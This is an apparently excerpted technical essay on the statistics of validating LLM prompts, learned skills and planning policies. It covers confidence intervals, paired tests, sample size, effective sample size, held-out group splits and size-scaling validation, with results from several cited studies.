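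Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all accuracies, and the intervals contain the true accuracy less often when a procedure is highly accurate. For a true accuracy of 95% and 60 instances, a direct calculation gives 81%.

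For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from the accuracy under test instead of the observed score.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both run from about 86% to 98% for 57 correct out of 60. In the case where the normal interval contains the true accuracy 81% of the time, the Wilson interval contains it 97% of the time. The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. Miller recommends the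 normal formula, arguing that the central limit theorem applies whenever there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works for sets of several thousand, but prompt and skill optimisers rarely have that many.

None of these methods is new or hard to apply. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, contains only routines that are decades old.

### Comparing two procedures

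An optimiser usually has to decide whether a changed procedure is better than the current one. If both have run on the same instances, each instance contributes +1 for a gain, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. Write c for the churn and d for the net change, both as shares of all instances. The standard error of the net change is then

√[(c − d²)/n]

The skill library from the previous section had 10 gains and 2 regressions on 94 questions, a net gain of 8.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to 6.1 and make the improvement look much less certain. Pairing the results by question helps because a question that is hard with the skills is usually hard without them, so its difficulty cancels out. With only 12 changed results, the normal approximation is rough, giving p = 0.017 compared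 with 0.039 from McNemar's exact test.

The same formula shows how large a validation set has to be. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with the usual threshold of p < 0.05,

n ≈ 7.85 × (c − d²)/d²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. The answer depends heavily on churn. The table gives the number of instances needed to detect an improvement of 5 points.

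| Churn | Gains | Regressions | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | about 620 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.5% | about 930 |

Without pairing, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 instances for each procedure.

The churn is fairly predictable before the comparison is run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference is close to a(1 − a), the variance of a single model's results at accuracy a. At 70% accuracy, this means a churn of about 21%, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 660 instances. Tank and Nama's spreadsheet agents had a similar churn, with 22% to 25% of results changing for MiniMax-M2.7.

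The skill optimisers that Zhou and colleagues studied used at most 30 validation tasks. If six of 30 results (20%) change, all six must be gains for McNemar's exact test to give p below 0.05. Five gains and one regression give p = 0.22. A set of this size can therefore confirm a 20-point improvement but is unlikely to confirm a 5-point one.

### What repeated runs reduce

When instances are scarce, an obvious remedy is to run each one several times. This reduces the part of the variation that comes from the agent's own randomness. The other part comes from which instances happened to be in the sample, and more runs leave it unchanged. If instance i passes with probability xᵢ and the agent runs it K times, the variance of the average score is

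[variance of xᵢ + (average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ))/K] / n

Miller works through the case of pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of xᵢ is then 1/12 and the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is 1/6. Compared with one run per instance, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For a validation set of 40 instances, the results are as follows.

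| Design | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 instances, one run each | 40 | 7.9 |
| 40 instances, four runs each | 160 | 5.6 |
| 40 instances, unlimited runs | – | 4.6 |
| 160 instances, one run each | 160 | 4.0 |

New instances are therefore better than repeated runs when both take the same effort. New instances often take more, because someone has to write and check each one.

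Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though this seems to take less computation. In his example of true-or-false questions answered in a single token, the model always gets a question right at temperature zero if it gets it right 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always gets it wrong if its normal rate is 40%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

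Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons. The same instances tend to be hard for both procedures, so pairing already removes much of the variation between instances, and most of what remains is the agent's randomness. According to Wang, two typical models must differ by about 12 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, to reach p < 0.05 without pairing or averaging over repeated runs. Either technique alone lowers this to about 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped even more when comparing two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, because variation between tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers.

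Two prompts for the same model should be closely matched unless one of them overgeneralises. A rule that helps on one kind of instance and harms another creates real differences between instances, which averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove, however many runs there are. Repeated runs also can't add a kind of instance that is missing from the sample.

### Experiments with small validation sets

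*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early test of validation size, compared two ways of improving a prompt on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One was ProTeGi, an optimiser that rewrites the instructions based on errors. The other searched for a good set of worked examples among the model's own correct answers. With about 50 validation instances per task and Google's PaLM 2, rewriting the instructions raised average test accuracy from 60.3% to 68.1%, and selecting examples raised it to 72.9%.

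Wan and colleagues then cut the validation sets to 10 and to 5 instances. The rewritten instructions did no better than the original "Let's think step by step", while example selection lost little accuracy. One likely reason is that a poor choice of examples does less harm than a poor choice of instructions. Even randomly chosen examples scored 66.9% with the full validation sets, well above no examples. ProTeGi also bases its revisions on the errors it makes on the validation set, so a smaller set gave it fewer errors to use as well as noisier scores for choosing among the revisions. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

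In *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of validation problems affects the choice between ready-made prompts. They scored 250 prompts with Llama 3 8B on 1,319 validation problems in school mathematics, then repeatedly resampled 10, 50, 100 or 500 of the results. With 10 problems, the prompt with the best validation score could be far from the best on the test set, and this was also true to a lesser extent with 50 and 100. This is what the standard error predicts. At an accuracy of 50%, it is 15.8 percentage points on 10 problems, 5.0 on 100 and 1.4 on all 1,319. The number of problems needed depends on how much the prompts differ in accuracy. If most of them are within a few points of each other, 100 problems are too few to rank them reliably.

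Bad prompts are much easier to identify than the best one. With a churn of 30%, detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 50 instances, compared with 930 for 5 points. Schneider and colleagues use this to reduce the number of runs. Their program scores many prompts on a few instances, drops the worse half, doubles the number of instances for the rest, and repeats. A good prompt can still be dropped early by chance, so the program goes through this process several times, sometimes starting with fewer prompts and more instances, a schedule called Hyperband. It chooses the final prompt only from those that have run on the whole validation set.

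Over ten tasks and three models, the full method, which also predicts which prompts are worth trying, had an average test error of 0.150, where 0 is the best available prompt and 1 is the worst. Random search with the same number of runs had an average error of 0.214. The schedule accounts for a good part of the improvement. Hyperband with randomly chosen prompts reached a lower validation error than a version that used the predictor but ran every prompt on every instance.

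A more recent case involves two prompts that a small set could not distinguish. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) has three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An optimiser modelled on GEPA rewrote their prompts using a development set of 24 examples, and Ji then tested the results on 120 held-out examples.

| Prompts | Development set (24) | Held-out set (120) |
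|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 correct (62.5%) | 64 correct (53.33%) |
| Optimised, starting with the sceptic | 16 correct (66.7%) | 71 correct (59.17%) |
| Optimised, starting with the domain expert | 16 correct (66.7%) | 61 correct (50.83%) |

The two optimised versions tied on the development set but were 8.34 points apart on the held-out set. Ji describes this as overfitting that the small development set concealed. The evidence for overfitting is weak, because the domain-expert version gained only one example on the development set and lost three on the held-out set, while repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about four examples in 120.

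The difference between the two optimised versions is better supported. The sceptic version got right every held-out example that the domain-expert version did, and ten more. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.002, but this overstates the evidence because the sceptic version was the best of seven alternatives. Its advantage over the original is less certain. It corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced no new ones (p = 0.016), but correcting for the seven alternatives raises this to about 0.11. On a second set of 120 examples, it was again ahead by 5 points (p = 0.031).

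A tie on 24 examples is unsurprising even if the difference is real. If the two versions differ on ten of 120 examples, a random 24 will include none of those ten about 12% of the time, since (110/120)²⁴ = 0.12. On average it will include two, and even if both favour the same version, p = 0.5. Reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six such examples, all favouring the same version, and at this rate a set needs about 72 examples to include six on average.

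## What variety a validation set needs

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every validation instance is an independent random draw from the instances met in use. Many validation sets are simply what somebody could collect. Suppose a share v of the collection belongs to some kind of instance, and the procedure fails on a share g of that kind. The chance of seeing at least one such failure among n instances is

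1 − (1 − vg)ⁿ

If v is zero, the chance is zero for every n, which is why 6,000 unflown tickets could not expose the 24-hour refund rule. If v is small but not zero, a larger set helps, but slowly. If partly flown tickets made up only 0.5% of the collection instead of 10%, the set would need 598 tickets instead of 29 to have a 95% chance of including one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats size and variety as separate requirements for safety tests. The sample must be large enough, its inputs must represent those met in deployment, and passing must be evidence about more than the prompts tested. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps only with sample size.

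### When 100 instances count as 18

Instances that resemble each other tend to pass or fail together, so each one adds less information than an unrelated instance would. Suppose a set of n instances consists of families of m related instances, such as ten rewordings of one ticket. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between scores in the same family. Each instance then contributes its own variance plus m − 1 covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average score is

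σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

Independent instances would give the same variance if there were only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

of them. This is the effective sample size. The term in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For 100 instances in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 18. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 9.4 points instead of 4.0.

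| Families | Instances in each | Total | Effective size when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Enlarging the families cannot raise the effective size above the number of families divided by ρ. A similar limit applies to repeated answers to one question. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

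Miller also recommends a clustered standard error, which can be estimated from the scores without assuming a single value of ρ. It adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of instances in the same family. *GYROval* (2026) cites a threshold of about 50 families, below which the estimate tends to be too small, so results from a set with ten families would look more precise than they are.

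The effective sample size applies to averages and can mislead when the aim is to catch a fault. Kaur applies it to families of test prompts and warns that it is an approximation. Suppose a procedure fails on every prompt in one family in ten. Ten families drawn at random include a failing one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Using the effective size of 18 instead would give 85%, which is too high. The correlation of 0.5 describes scores in general, but this fault affects whole families at once, so its correlation within a family is 1 and the ten families count as ten instances. Rules that are too broad often fail on whole families.

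### Estimating how much is still unseen

A sample from use can also indicate how many future instances will be of a kind it does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, is

share of future instances of unseen kinds ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose the airline samples 50 recent tickets, sorts them into kinds, and finds eight kinds with a single ticket each. The estimate is 8/50 = 16%.

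This works because a new ticket is in nearly the same position as any one of the 50 tickets compared with the other 49. Only the eight singletons, 16% of the tickets, are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 49, so a new ticket's chance of being a new kind is also about 16%. This isn't a failure rate, since the agent may handle some new kinds correctly. But even if the agent got all 50 tickets right, its accuracy in use could be as low as about 84% if it failed on every unseen kind.

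The estimate is rough at this size. Its standard error is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. If five kinds appear twice, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the tickets are independent draws from the stream the agent will meet, and that the stream doesn't change. A curated set can badly violate the first assumption. If someone collected five tickets of each kind they could think of, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be 0%, however many kinds they had forgotten. Tickets that arrive in batches also make the estimate too low, because kinds that would have appeared once appear several times.

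The estimate also requires someone to define the kinds. If the airline sorts tickets by route and payment method, it may find no singletons and still miss that some tickets are partly flown. If it sorts them too finely, every ticket is its own kind and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition separates instances that might need different treatment, which requires some idea of how the procedure could fail.

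A simpler way to check an existing validation set is to draw a fresh sample of instances from use and count those whose kind is missing from the set. This check needs the same definitions, but the validation set need not be a random sample.

### Holding out whole groups

A random split can put closely related tasks in both the training and validation sets. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, has three variants of each scenario, with different names and values. If an agent learns from two variants and is validated on the third, a good score may show only that it remembers the scenario. A group split keeps all three variants in the same set. The choice of group depends on how the procedure will be used. Testing whether a skill works for another profession requires holding out a whole profession, and the same applies to tools and models.

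*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark for comparing these kinds of transfer. It has 382 workplace tasks covering six technology roles, such as data scientist and project manager, and 22 skills, such as handling PDFs. Its ordinary split divides the tasks within each combination of role and skill, so the test tasks are new but the role and skill are familiar. Other splits change the role or the model.

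| What changes | How the skill was learned | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | From one task | −0.2 points |
| Task | From five tasks | +4.9 points |
| Task, same role | From project managers' PDF tasks | +11.7 points |
| Task, same role | From data scientists' PDF tasks | +6.2 points |
| Role | From the other role's PDF tasks | −4.8 to −7.5 points |
| Model | From one model's runs | 36.0% to 59.4% correct |
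| Model | From all the models' runs | 73.1% correct |

The first two rows show the change in the share of checks passed compared with a hand-written skill, averaged over five learning systems on PDF, spreadsheet and slide tasks. Gains on the training tasks predicted test results poorly. After learning from one task, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points in training but lost 2.7 on the test. Learning from five tasks helped on average, but two of the systems accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, since five similar tasks might have worked as well as five different ones.

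The result for models is better evidence for variety, because Belikova and colleagues fixed the number of runs used to learn each skill. But the pooled runs came from all the models, so the 73.1% doesn't measure how well the skills would work for a model outside the pool.

A plausible cause of the loss across roles is that project managers extract text from PDFs to write summaries, while data scientists extract data for analysis, so advice that suits one can mislead the other. This comparison covers a single skill, but it shows how a harmful change could pass validation. A validation set containing only project managers' tasks would show a gain of 11.7 points. Even a set split equally between the two roles would show an average gain of 2 to 3 points, so an acceptance rule based only on the average would keep the skill.

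How broadly a skill is written may also matter. Before any learning, Belikova and colleagues gave 13 models either hand-written skills, each for one concrete scenario, or model-written skills that covered a topic more broadly. The hand-written skills changed the pass rate by 0.1 points on average, and the broader ones raised it by 2.7. The paper's headline gain of 2.8 points comes from choosing the better of the two for each model after seeing the scores.

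### New kinds in the held-out set only

A validation set used to accept changes cannot also be an untouched check on them. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks in each of three domains into 80 for learning, 20 for validation and 40 held out. The agent keeps a change if the validation score doesn't fall. The program scores the resulting version on the held-out tasks, but those scores never affect what the agent learns or which changes it keeps.

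In two of the domains, the held-out set also contains kinds of task that appear in neither learning nor validation. Twelve of the 40 office tasks concern denied access or documents that must not be published, and twelve of the 40 manufacturing questions concern new groups of data tables. A change that breaks only these tasks passes validation and can't be noticed until the held-out set is scored.

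Twelve tasks were too few to measure the effect of learning. With the model MiniMax M2.5, an agent that revised its prompt went from solving two of the twelve held-out office tasks to solving four, but so did an agent that learned nothing, purely because results vary between runs. Eight of the 80 office tasks used for learning involve drafting content, but by accident none of the held-out tasks do, so the benchmark can't show whether lessons about drafting carry over.

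The third domain, coding, contains only bug fixes. Li and colleagues report that seven of nine learning runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by more than the noise they had measured, while none of the same model's runs did so on office or manufacturing tasks. For each run, they subtracted the change in an unchanged agent's score. In coding that score fell every time, so the subtraction raised every reported gain. Without it, only three of the nine gains exceed the measured noise. Either way, the result covers only bug fixing and would not justify using the learned instructions for another kind of programming.

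### Gains on tasks that a teacher had solved

A large gain on familiar tasks can be useful and still be weak evidence of a gain on new ones. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) evaluate a product that their company, Zep, sells for turning an agent's successful runs into skills. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task in three benchmarks. The product wrote skills from the runs that passed, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

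Sorting the tasks by the teacher's result shows where the gains came from.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer service | 40 that the teacher always passed | +17.0 points |
| Bank customer service | 27 that it sometimes passed | +5.0 points |
| Bank customer service | 30 that it never passed | +0.6 points |
| Enterprise operations | 330 that it passed | +11.0 to +18.2 points |
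| Enterprise operations | 295 that it failed | +2.0 to +5.6 points |
| AppWorld | 96 whose own run contributed to a skill | +5.9 to +22.2 points |
| AppWorld | 48 other variants of the same scenarios | −1.4 to +2.1 points, with one exception of +9.0 |

Tasks that the teacher failed may also be too hard for the weaker models, even with help, so the first five rows don't prove that the skills fail to transfer. The AppWorld variants come closer to testing transfer because they are new instances of a scenario for which a skill exists. But the weaker models already passed 69% to 93% of AppWorld tasks without skills, which left little room for improvement. Some of the gain on the banking tasks may come from remembered facts, because the skills contain the names of certain tools that the agent normally has to search for. Those names end in numbers it cannot guess.

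One AppWorld scenario shows why a validation set should include more than one variant per scenario. One variant asks for songs that the user has liked and downloaded, and another asks for songs that the user has liked or downloaded. The system merged the two procedures and kept only one rule, and performance on the scenario fell in two of the nine comparisons. A validation set with only one variant per scenario might well have missed this error.

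Chalef and colleagues say their main experiments leave open whether the skills transfer to new tasks. Their best evidence of transfer comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which the small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs. In rooms absent from training, its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4%, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the prompt already contained a worked example of the right type of chore. However, training had included all six types of chore, and on one type, which involves two objects, the success rate went from 41% to 37% in the first set-up. The average improvement therefore supports using the skills in new rooms, but not for new types of chore.

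### Choosing a varied subset

When a large pool of labelled instances exists but scoring them all costs too much, a program can pick a varied subset. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, do this in two stages:

1. Before optimisation, the program groups the pool by meaning. It takes ten examples from across the groups and ten more from the pairs that are furthest apart in meaning.
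2. During optimisation, it records the model's confidence on each example under every candidate prompt. If two examples have a correlation above 0.9, it treats them as redundant. It replaces half of the redundant examples with ones that differ most from them in meaning.

The second stage directly addresses effective sample size. In one run, it cut the share of redundant examples from 19% to 10%. It still doesn't guarantee variety, since the 20 examples that Dong and colleagues print after one round include the same dialogue twice.

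They tested the method with three prompt optimisers, two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini) and two datasets. The final prompts scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on test data than prompts chosen with 20 random examples. Grouping by meaning alone gained 0.6 to 4.0 points. The results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point instead of 4. Using 30 selected examples instead of 20 brought no clear improvement.

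These figures show that varied examples help an optimiser find a better prompt. Dong and colleagues did not plant faulty prompts and count how many each subset caught, so the experiment doesn't measure detection. Variety may help less with detection, because a near miss is close in meaning to a valid case. For example, a ticket that mentions one completed flight may look almost identical to one that doesn't. A program that selects examples far apart in meaning could easily skip the near miss. It also can't select a kind of case that is missing from the pool.

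When a program selects validation examples because they are unusual or because candidate prompts score differently on them, the average score on those examples no longer estimates accuracy in use. The subset is suitable for choosing between prompts, but reporting how well the chosen prompt works requires a separate random sample.

### Procedures that tie on validation

Several procedures can score equally well on a validation set and behave differently elsewhere. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem in machine learning "underspecification". They trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only details such as the random seed. The resulting models scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on shifted data, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from training. The ordinary held-out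 data did not show which model would handle those cases better.

The same can happen with written procedures. In the AFTER experiments with five training tasks, the systems Hermes and Memento improved their training scores by almost the same amount (3.7 and 3.8 points), but on new tasks Hermes gained 18.0 points and Memento 2.0. The tests were small and the two systems started from different scores, so the exact difference is uncertain. In Fu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the prompts that did best on small puzzles did worst on larger ones.

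Changing the data doesn't always change how the candidates rank. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, the better classifiers mostly stayed ahead, probably because classifying the new images took much the same abilities as classifying the old ones. The ranking is more likely to change when handling the new instances correctly depends on a condition that the old ones never tested.

This suggests a way to find instances worth adding. One can learn several procedures from the same training set, run them all on unlabelled instances from use, and look at the cases where they disagree. If each case has a single right answer, at least one procedure must be wrong on it, and a person needs to label only these cases. The method misses any mistake that all the procedures share. If every run had produced the 24-hour rule, all the procedures would refund the partly flown tickets, and comparing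 them would not reveal the error.

### What variety costs

With a fixed number of instances, covering more kinds leaves fewer of each. The table shows 60 instances divided equally between kinds, including one kind on which the procedure fails always, half the time, or a fifth of the time. The last column gives the highest failure rate for that kind that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after seeing no failures among its instances.

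| Kinds | Instances of each | Chance of seeing a failure: always fails | Fails half the time | Fails a fifth of the time | Highest plausible failure rate if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% | 14% |
| 6 | 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 89% | 26% |
| 12 | 5 | 100% | 97% | 67% | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 100% | 88% | 49% | 63% |
| 60 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% | 95% |

A rule that is missing a condition often fails on every case of a certain kind, so a few cases of that kind are enough to reveal the problem. It therefore makes sense to look for overly broad rules by testing a few cases each of many kinds. Measuring how often a procedure fails on one kind takes many more cases of that kind.

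Checking many kinds of ticket also produces false alarms. Suppose an agent makes random errors on 5% of tickets of every kind. With twelve kinds and five tickets of each, the chance that at least one kind has two or more errors is 24%. The chance that at least one has three or more is only 1.4%. Two failures out of five are a reason to collect more tickets of that kind, while five out of five almost certainly indicate a real fault.

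### Reporting scores by kind

A single average can hide both a procedure's faults and the test's limits. Li and colleagues ran an unchanged DeepSeek agent twelve times on the same 40 manufacturing questions, and it averaged 41%. Their results look very different when grouped by family.

| Families of question | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, purchase receipts, tax, utilities | 12 | 98% |
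| Commodities, revenue and cost, expense details | 10 | 44% |
| The other six | 18 | 0.5% |

A learned procedure can hardly cause a regression on the 18 questions that the agent almost never gets right, which effectively leaves 22 questions for detecting regressions. Similarly, there is little room for a gain on the 12 questions that the agent almost always gets right.

A report by kind should give each kind's number of instances, score, confidence interval and share of the instances in use. It should also list any known kinds that the set lacks. The shares matter because a set with equal numbers of each kind has a misleading average. If the airline tested 30 unflown and 30 partly flown tickets, the 24-hour rule would score about 47.5% overall. Weighting the two scores by their shares in use gives 85.5%, the score the airline would get in use. The weighted score has a standard error of 3.6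 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a random sample of 60, so in this case the more varied set also gives a more precise estimate.

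## Validating policies on larger and unfamiliar instances

A planning program can find the best solution to a small problem but run out of time or memory on a large one. One workaround is to learn a policy from the program's solutions to small problems and use it on large ones. The policy is then used on instances larger than any in the training set, so a validation set of small problems can't show how it handles them.

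A planning domain defines types of object and possible actions, and each instance adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the task is to restack a set of blocks. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy for each domain to imitate an optimal planner. The policy is a neural network that estimates how far each state is from the goal, and it takes the action that leads to the state with the lowest estimate. Training makes 100 passes over the data, called epochs. Each epoch produces a slightly different policy, and the researchers used validation to choose which one to keep.

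### Making the problems larger until the policy fails

Earlier methods scored every policy on one fixed set of problems a little larger than the training problems. Gros and colleagues generate the validation set while the policy is running:

1. The program starts at size n₀ + 1, where size is the number of objects and n₀ is the largest size in the training set.
2. It works out which combinations of objects add up to that size. Ten times, it picks a combination at random and has an instance generator build a problem from it.
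3. It runs the policy on the ten problems. A run fails if it takes more than L steps, where L is three times the average length of the planner's solutions to the largest training problems.
4. It records the share of problems solved, called the coverage. If the coverage is at least 30%, it moves to the next size and repeats steps 2 and 3. Otherwise it stops.
5. It adds up the coverages for all the sizes it tried. The sum is the policy's validation score.

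Suppose two policies learned from problems with up to 14 objects and then had these invented results:

| Size | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Policy B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | – | – | – | 3.2 |

Both policies would score 100% on a fixed set of sizes 15 to 17, and adding more problems of those sizes wouldn't separate them. The usual training loop replaces the stored policy only when a new one scores higher, so the first policy to solve every problem stays, even if a later one can solve much larger problems. A policy can get a perfect score early by luck. The fixed sets that Gros and colleagues used for comparison had 12 problems, and a policy that solves 90% of such problems has a 28% chance of solving all 12.

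Ten problems per size is also a small sample. A policy that solves 40% of the problems at some size will solve fewer than three out of ten about 17% of the time, and validation will then stop too soon.

The training and validation sizes must not overlap. Gros and colleagues warn that if they do, the best-scoring policy may have learned to generalise only up to the largest size the two sets share.

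### Measuring coverage at each size

Gros and colleagues compared the chosen policies by testing them on fresh problems, starting from the smallest size. At each size, the program generates problems until the 90% confidence interval for coverage extends no more than 5 percentage points either way. This takes about 270 problems when coverage is 50% and about 100 when it is 90%. The evaluation ends when coverage has been below 30% at two sizes in a row.

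Such an interval has zero width when every run has the same result, and the published algorithm sets no minimum number of runs. Some coverages near 0% and 100% may therefore be based on very few problems.

A curve of a policy's coverage size by size is more informative than its results on a standard test set. The test sets from the 2023 International Planning Competition have large gaps between sizes. A Blocksworld policy's coverage on them was 0% or 100% at most sizes, which hid the gradual decline that the size-by-size evaluation showed.

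The next table gives the largest size each chosen policy reached before the evaluation ended. "Fixed loss" means choosing the policy whose predictions were closest to the planner's solutions on the fixed set, and "fixed coverage" means choosing the policy that solved the most problems in that set.

| Domain | Largest training size | Fixed loss | Fixed coverage | Dynamic validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
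| Blocksworld | 14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 15 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 15 | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper | 15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Visitall | 49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |
| Logistics | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Dynamic validation selected the best-scaling policy in all nine domains. All three methods picked from the same training runs, so the differences in scaling come entirely from how they selected a policy. In Rovers and Logistics, the policy selected by loss failed at sizes smaller than the largest training problems. Its predictions were close to the planner's on average, but a few wrong choices can make a long plan fail.

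Dynamic validation took about eight times as long as fixed coverage validation, though the extra time is needed only during training. It also used more problems than the fixed sets did, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger problems and how much from a larger sample. A fixed set of several hundred problems with sizes 15 to 17 would help separate the two effects.

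### What an instance generator presupposes

Dynamic validation needs a program that can generate valid problems of any size and a way to grade the results. Grading is easy in planning, because it only requires carrying out the actions and checking whether they reach the goal. Generating problems can be harder. Gros and colleagues left out the puzzle game Sokoban because its generator gives an error whenever it produces an unsolvable level, so they would have had to run it repeatedly.

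The generator also determines what a larger problem looks like. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, the number of objects is

n = 3 × children + trays + sandwiches + 3

and there must be at least as many sandwiches as children. If there is also at least one child and one tray, 15 combinations have size 16, the first validation size. Nine of them have one child, five have two, and one has three. Choosing uniformly among combinations therefore produces many problems with one child and a surplus of trays or sandwiches. A policy could score well on these and do badly in a crowded canteen.

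A follow-up, also titled *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, shows how much the source of the problems can matter. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) used dynamic validation to choose improved policies, and their Rovers policy still had at least 30% coverage at size 100, the largest size tested. On the harder Rovers problems from the 2023 competition, it solved 37%, while the conventional planner LAMA-first solved 58%. The cause of this result is unclear, because the competition problems may have been larger or built differently, and each run had a one-minute limit.

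The same experiments included a policy that overgeneralised because of its training data. Müller and colleagues had a network score actions directly, which is faster than scoring every state an action could lead to. The network predicted the cost of the planner's actions well, but it gave nearly the same scores to other actions. In Blocksworld, the resulting policy reached only size 5, while a policy that scored states reached size 52. The training data contained only actions the planner had chosen, so a network that rated every action as good could still fit them. When the researchers penalised the network for rating any other action as highly as the planner's, the policy reached size 54.

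Validating a policy on larger instances tests only how well it handles an increase in size. It would have exposed the prompts that did well on three-object puzzles and badly on larger ones. But an airline that validated on generated bookings with more and more passengers would never test a partly flown ticket unless the generator had a setting for one.

### More training levels for reinforcement learning

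Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward, so it doesn't need a planner to imitate. Researchers used to test such policies mostly on the same game levels they had trained on, so they couldn't tell a general skill from a memorised route. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles and monsters, to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train on any number of them and test on new ones. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small neural network and a deeper one.

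| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For both networks, the generalisation gap fell from about 33 points with 100 levels to under 2 points with 16,000. In maze navigation, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and closed only at around 128,000.

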